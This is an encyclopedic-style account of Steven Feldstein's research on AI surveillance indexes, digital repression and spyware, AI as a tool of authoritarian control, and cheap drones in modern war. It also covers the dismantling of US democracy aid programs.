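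The evidence that AI surveillance was spreading fast was weaker. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom, had found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries in 2018, and Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65 a year later. He presented this as growth, but he had used different methods and conceded that it was "nearly impossible" to say in which year a given system was in use. Freedom House may have missed some of the 29 extra countries. Greitens (2020) compared several such counts and suggested that the policy debate had underestimated how far and how fast Chinese surveillance technology was spreading.

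The index's main limit is that buying a system does not prove that a government abused it. Feldstein said so repeatedly. He called the technology "value neutral" and wrote that he had not separated lawful from unlawful surveillance, partly because too much of what governments did with it was hidden. He thought the quality of a country's government, including its courts and human rights record, mattered most in whether it would use the tools for repression. He told the Associated Press, in a report that Business Recorder carried, that he hoped citizens would "ask tougher questions" about how governments used the technology.

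The paper's most striking case of abuse came from *The Wall Street Journal*, which had reported that Huawei technicians helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents by intercepting messages and tracking phones. The index could miss such abuse because neither method was among the three kinds of surveillance that Feldstein counted.

*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, argued that the count was too low because Hikvision alone sold AI cameras in virtually every country. It also argued that the count was unreliable because some of the sources described ordinary cameras, including Chinese and South Korean projects from 2009 that used no AI. IPVM added that ranking companies by number of countries favored those, like Huawei and IBM, that publicized their projects.

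Feldstein had a good answer to the first objection. He wanted to measure government use on a large scale, and a few cameras in a police department were much less informative than a thousand linked to a command center. He accepted much of the second objection and removed the Axis cameras IPVM had identified and a privately run Canadian shopping mall. IPVM still found the work impressive for such a small team.

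He published an updated index in 2022, titled *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*. Carnegie's map page, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still shows the 176-country version.

| Countries | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 176 | 179 |
| Using AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

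The 2019 paper also gives the smart policing figure as 53. The rise from 75 countries to 97 doesn't measure growth exactly, because the later version covered "big data" as well as AI and added social media surveillance.

### Evidence on China in Africa, May 2020

In 2019 and 2020 Feldstein also consulted for the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, researching how governments used digital tools for political ends. He was writing *The Rise of Digital Repression* at the same time, and in February 2020 he flew to Ethiopia to interview people for it.

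He drew on that trip in his testimony to the US-China commission on May 8. Ethiopia had shut down the internet, censored websites and spied on journalists, and the Chinese company ZTE had built most of its telecom network. But the Citizen Lab had traced the spyware to Israeli, Italian and German companies. The former head of the agency behind most of this repression told Feldstein that Ethiopia had bought from all three countries, as well as from the United States and China. The former official had an obvious interest in denying Chinese influence, but the Citizen Lab's findings support his account of the purchases. Ethiopia is not among the 75 countries in the 2019 index, so a government could be highly repressive online without any of the systems Feldstein had counted.

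In his written *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2020), Feldstein reported that Chinese technology companies were active in at least 47 of Africa's 54 countries. Thirteen countries had advanced surveillance systems, and nine of those were building safe cities, all with Huawei. He did not explain why Nigeria and Rwanda, which were in the 2019 index, were no longer on the list.

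Feldstein concluded that safe cities were most likely not a major tool of repression in Africa. Repression there still depended on people. Most governments lacked the money and trained staff to use such systems against whole populations, and they preferred internet shutdowns, arrests and spyware aimed at particular critics. Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe, which had stronger security forces, could make more use of the technology. He expected safe cities to become more common and more harmful. He found too little evidence to say that China was routinely trading surveillance systems for Africans' data, although a deal between CloudWalk and Zimbabwe suggested such an exchange.

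Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, had just urged the commissioners to take the opposite approach. According to the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Strategic Aims in Africa* (2020), Sun said that China's intention to export its political model mattered more at this stage than whether the effort was working. Sun was speaking mainly about training for African politicians and journalists, whose results may take a generation to appear. Feldstein's test is more useful for surveillance equipment, because a government can't use a camera network for repression if nobody can operate it.

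He recommended that Congress create an expert commission to propose rules for digital surveillance, and that it pay for a digital rights fund run by DRL, his old bureau. He also recommended grants or cheap loans to help American companies compete with subsidized Chinese bids. He listed "smart city systems", the broader category from which safe cities had developed, among the technologies that deserved this help. Without binding rules on how these systems were used, the money could have helped American companies sell African governments the same kind of equipment he was warning about.

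## The Carnegie Endowment, 2020–2026

Feldstein was still an outside contributor to Carnegie when he testified about China's role in Africa in May 2020. Later that year he became a full-time senior fellow there. His CV lists him as a policy volunteer in the 2020 presidential campaign of Joe Biden, his former committee chairman. He did not return to government after Biden won, but he took part in official work on technology. In 2022 he belonged to a working group for the Summit for Democracy, a Biden initiative. He was also a consultant to a task force on internet shutdowns run by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promote internet freedom.

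He became director of Carnegie's Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program in the summer of 2026, most likely in late August or early September. He succeeded Thomas Carothers, an authority on how governments and charities support democracy abroad. Feldstein's Carnegie staff page still listed him as a senior fellow in June, and Carnegie Europe's *Thomas Carothers* still listed Carothers as director on August 22. By September 7, Carnegie India's site listed Feldstein as director. Staff pages can be out of date, so he may have taken over somewhat earlier. The program also works on armed conflict, political polarization and gender equality, which are mostly outside his own research.

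### *The Rise of Digital Repression*

Feldstein's first book, which Oxford University Press published in 2021, examines why governments choose different digital tools to control dissent. He sorted the tools into five groups: surveillance, censorship, disinformation and online harassment, internet shutdowns, and the arrest or prosecution of people for what they post. The AI surveillance he had counted in 2019 is only part of the surveillance group.

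Feldstein did field research in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia. Thai authorities prosecuted people for online posts, often under laws against insulting the monarchy. In the Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte's supporters flooded social media with disinformation and abuse of his critics, while the internet stayed mostly open. Ethiopia's government cut off internet access during unrest, which requires little technical skill.

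Feldstein concluded that digital repression mostly extends ordinary repression. Governments that already jailed opponents and censored newspapers were the most likely to use it. Their methods depended on their leaders, how capable the state was, and how far the country's technology had developed.

This does not necessarily contradict his 2019 index, in which a country's type of government was a poor predictor of whether it used AI surveillance. The index recorded which systems a government had, while the book examined what governments did to their critics.

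The book compared countries using expert ratings collected by the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. An expert who already considers a government brutal may also rate it harshly on digital repression without much direct evidence. That would make the link between the two kinds of repression look stronger than it is.

The book won the 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order, a $100,000 prize from the University of Louisville. The award honors a particular idea rather than a lifetime's achievement, which suited Feldstein, who had been a researcher for only a few years.

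### The spyware inventory

The 2019 AI index left out commercial spyware, software that private companies sell to governments to secretly break into phones and computers. Feldstein later published a separate global inventory of this spyware.

The inventory lists governments that public evidence connects to purchases of spyware or of digital forensics tools, which copy the contents of a phone once the police have it. In the 2023 version, which he prepared with Brian Kot, at least 74 governments had bought one or the other since 2011, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies. V-Dem counted about 90 countries of each type at the time, so roughly half of the world's autocracies and a third of its democracies were on the list. Companies based in or connected to Israel had supplied 56 of the 74 governments, whereas Chinese companies had been the main suppliers in the AI index.

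Feldstein and Kot also argued that demand was the main reason the industry kept growing despite scandals and sanctions. When one company went bankrupt or came under sanctions, others were ready to serve its customers. If they are right, blacklisting individual companies will achieve little unless governments also stop buying.

The total of 74 governments covers two different products, forensic tools and spyware. Police in a democracy may use forensic tools openly and with a warrant, while spyware works only if the target does not know about it. The number of governments known to have hacked phones secretly is therefore smaller than 74. However, governments hide spyware purchases, and researchers often learn of one only after finding traces on a victim's phone.

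### AI for rulers and for their opponents

Feldstein's most recent account of AI and repression is *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), which he wrote with Shreya Joshi to introduce ten essays by members of Carnegie's Digital Democracy Network, a group of researchers and activists. He had edited an earlier collection from the network, *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (2025). Feldstein and Joshi wrote that AI offers authoritarian leaders "scale, speed, and efficiency". With AI, security forces can search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could by hand. The cost of running advanced models is also falling, so governments with less money and fewer skilled staff can use them.

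Cheaper AI could remove part of the obstacle Feldstein described in Africa in 2020, because software can now do some of the analysts' work. A government would still need cameras, data and enough reliable police officers to act on the results.

His list of advantages has also changed. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, he named three: AI made rulers less dependent on agents who might be disloyal, it cost less than older surveillance, and it worked especially well against challenges from outside the regime. The new list includes cost, now described as efficiency, but omits the more original argument about loyalty.

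As evidence that repression is growing, Feldstein and Joshi used an index of surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. The average country's score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in highly repressive countries, such as China, Russia and Myanmar, and in countries with historically low scores, such as the United States, Argentina and Italy. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91, but this is weak evidence because a country can cross the average without changing its behavior if the average moves.

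They called AI "undoubtedly" a big factor in the increase. The index cannot establish that, because it also counts practices that do not need AI, such as internet shutdowns, which a government can carry out by ordering telephone companies to cut access. They also noted that elected leaders in some democracies had turned against democratic norms. Such leaders might have increased surveillance and censorship even if AI had not improved.

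Their starting point is that in 2021 AI was used "primarily by a small number of repressive states", led by China. This is also hard to accept, because Feldstein's own 2019 index had already found AI surveillance in both democracies and autocracies. The claim makes sense only if it refers to heavy or abusive use.

Feldstein and Joshi argued that technology also helps citizens, citing three countries where leaders had lost power. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and found ways to communicate outside the state-controlled media, which contributed to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's election defeat. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to mobilize anger at nepotism and forced their leaders out.

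These are good examples of governments failing to control information. Nepal's government banned most major social media platforms days before it fell in 2025, and Bangladesh's shut down the internet during the protests of 2024. But the tools in all three examples are mainly phones, social media and independent journalism, so the examples show that digital technology can help an opposition, not whether AI does. AI may favor governments more than phones did, since governments hold the bank records, camera footage and other data that it can search.

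Other researchers doubt that AI gives rulers as much control as its promoters promise. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), agrees with Feldstein and Joshi that AI adds speed and scale, but notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still protests. It acknowledges that surveillance probably prevents some protests, which is hard to measure because nobody can count protests that didn't happen.

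*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run. But it questions whether governments can use AI to stop opponents across a whole population before they act. Any system that flags suspects needs a cutoff, and mistakes in either direction do damage. If a government screened 50 million adults for 5,000 organizers with a system that judged 99% of people correctly, it would catch 4,950 organizers but also flag about 500,000 people who had done nothing. Raising the cutoff would reduce the false alarms but let more organizers escape. The article describes a cycle of tightening and abrupt loosening, using China as an example.

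Russia shows how much a government can do without solving that problem. The Signal (2023), introducing an interview with Feldstein, described how the authorities first used facial recognition to find people who had already joined protests and, after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, began to intercept protesters before they could demonstrate. The police needed only to recognize people they already wanted to stop. Feldstein and Joshi's three advantages apply best to this kind of work.

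### *Bytes and Bullets*

While Feldstein was writing his second book, his biography on the AMEL Project's website said the book was about geopolitical rivalry in the digital age. The book that St. Martin's Press published in September 2026 is largely about war. Feldstein told Hendrix that he had wanted to move from what governments do to their own citizens to how they use technology against one another. He found it difficult to separate economic from military competition, because the countries competing for chips and cloud computing are also competing to build drones and military AI.

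Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 hastened his turn to writing about technology in war. He had expected the Ukrainians to hold out for two or three weeks at best before Russia installed a puppet government. Their survival surprised him, and he wanted to understand how technology had contributed to it. His publications fit this account, since none of the pre-invasion articles in his CV's selected list is mainly about war. Less than five weeks after the invasion began, he published an article in *Foreign Policy* on how the war had changed large technology companies, and by the end of 2022 he had written about Iranian drone sales to Russia and the internet's effect on the battlefield.

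He gave drones much of the credit for holding the line. This is truer of the later war than of its first weeks, when artillery did more than drones to stop the Russian advance on Kyiv, although small drones helped the gunners find targets. Drones became the main cause of casualties only later, as both sides learned to produce and use them in enormous numbers.

Feldstein attributed Ukraine's access to technology to changes in innovation since the Cold War. During the Cold War, he told Hendrix, the United States had a closed system. The government paid for most research, and its laboratories, or others it supported, kept important inventions for American weapons and computers. Mainly after 1989, technology became more open and production spread around the world. By 2022, a country under attack could buy useful parts from ordinary suppliers and adapt them for war.

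The contrast is broadly right but overstated. Bell Labs, a private laboratory, licensed the transistor to foreign companies in the early 1950s, and American businesses overtook the federal government as the main source of research money around 1980. Some military technology also remains closed. Ukraine could assemble small drones from commercial parts, but it depended on allied governments for Patriot missiles.

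In *Why the Pentagon Was So Spooked About the B–1 Bombers in England* (2026), Feldstein applied the book's argument to a recent scare. The United States had kept a dozen B-1 bombers worth an estimated $3.8 billion, a quarter of its fleet, at RAF Fairford to support its air war against Iran. In early October it suddenly flew them out. Intelligence suggested that Iran's Revolutionary Guard planned to launch armed drones at them from unmarked vans parked a quarter of a mile from the fence.

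Feldstein compared the plan to two operations from June 2025. In the first, Ukrainian agents assembled 150 drones inside Russia and hired unsuspecting truck drivers to take them close to five air bases. The drones, which cost less than $1,000 each, reportedly hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 12, about a fifth of Russia's working long-range bombers by Feldstein's account. In the second, Israeli agents hid drones and explosives in ordinary vehicles in Iran and used them to attack commanders and nuclear scientists.

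He concluded that military innovations now spread "more quickly than ever before". A group can download a drone design, or have an AI model produce one, and print the parts. In his account, an invention spreads gradually through early adopters, and then others imitate and adapt it until the inventor loses its advantage. He traced the pattern back to the English longbow at Agincourt in 1415 and the Japanese fleet that defeated Russia's in 1905.

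The examples show that cheap drones can threaten very expensive aircraft and that several countries have worked out how, but they are weaker evidence of imitation. Israel attacked twelve days after Ukraine did and had spent months hiding its weapons, so it can't have copied the Ukrainian operation. Iran could have learned from either attack, but it had suffered the Israeli one itself. The Fairford plot is known only from reported intelligence, because no attack took place.

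Even with cheap drones, these operations were not easy. Ukraine said it had prepared for a year and a half, and both it and Israel relied on professional intelligence services with agents deep inside enemy territory. A small armed group could copy the drone much more easily than the smuggling network. Designs can spread faster than the skills and organization needed to use them, as happened with the longbow. England had been winning battles with it since the 1340s, and France could easily obtain the bows, but France never raised archers on the same scale because they needed years of practice.

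The Irish Times (2026) called *Bytes and Bullets* "meticulously researched and deeply disturbing". The review appeared on August 18, before Feldstein drew the comparison with Fairford.

### The end of USAID and the cuts at DRL

While Feldstein was writing about war, the second Trump administration dismantled much of the work he had done in government. Carothers (2026) calculated in *America Walks Away from Global Democracy* that it had eliminated close to 90% of American democracy aid in less than six months. The administration closed USAID, including its democracy bureau. It also dismissed a significant share of DRL's staff and redirected the bureau toward causes including support for right-wing political forces in Europe.

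The cuts also hit internet freedom programs, the part of this work closest to Feldstein's research. DRL had paid for software to get around censorship and for training to help activists protect their phones and accounts. In 2020 Feldstein had asked Congress to give the bureau a new digital rights fund. Hendrix recalled in October 2026 that he and Feldstein had worked together on the subject of USAID's dismantling and the loss of these programs.

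Feldstein gave Carothers comments on a draft of the paper, but its conclusions are Carothers's own. In remarks on the wider trend, Feldstein and Joshi warned of a "shrinking pool of countries with the means to fight back" against digital repression, and they counted the United States among the places where such repression had increased.

It is uncertain how much the loss of American support will matter. Carothers expects it to weaken democracy in many countries, especially if the policy lasts, but he considers democracy mainly a domestic matter. Hungarians voted Orbán out even though the United States, Russia and China all wanted him to stay. That result supports some of the doubt Representative Clawson expressed to Feldstein in 2016 about what election aid achieves, but it doesn't settle the question for poorer or more repressive countries, where activists may have few other sources of money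 or protection.

The administration has also changed what American diplomats may say. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told State Department staff to "avoid opining on the fairness or integrity of an electoral process". Ten years earlier, Feldstein had questioned before Congress whether Sudan's election was legitimate.
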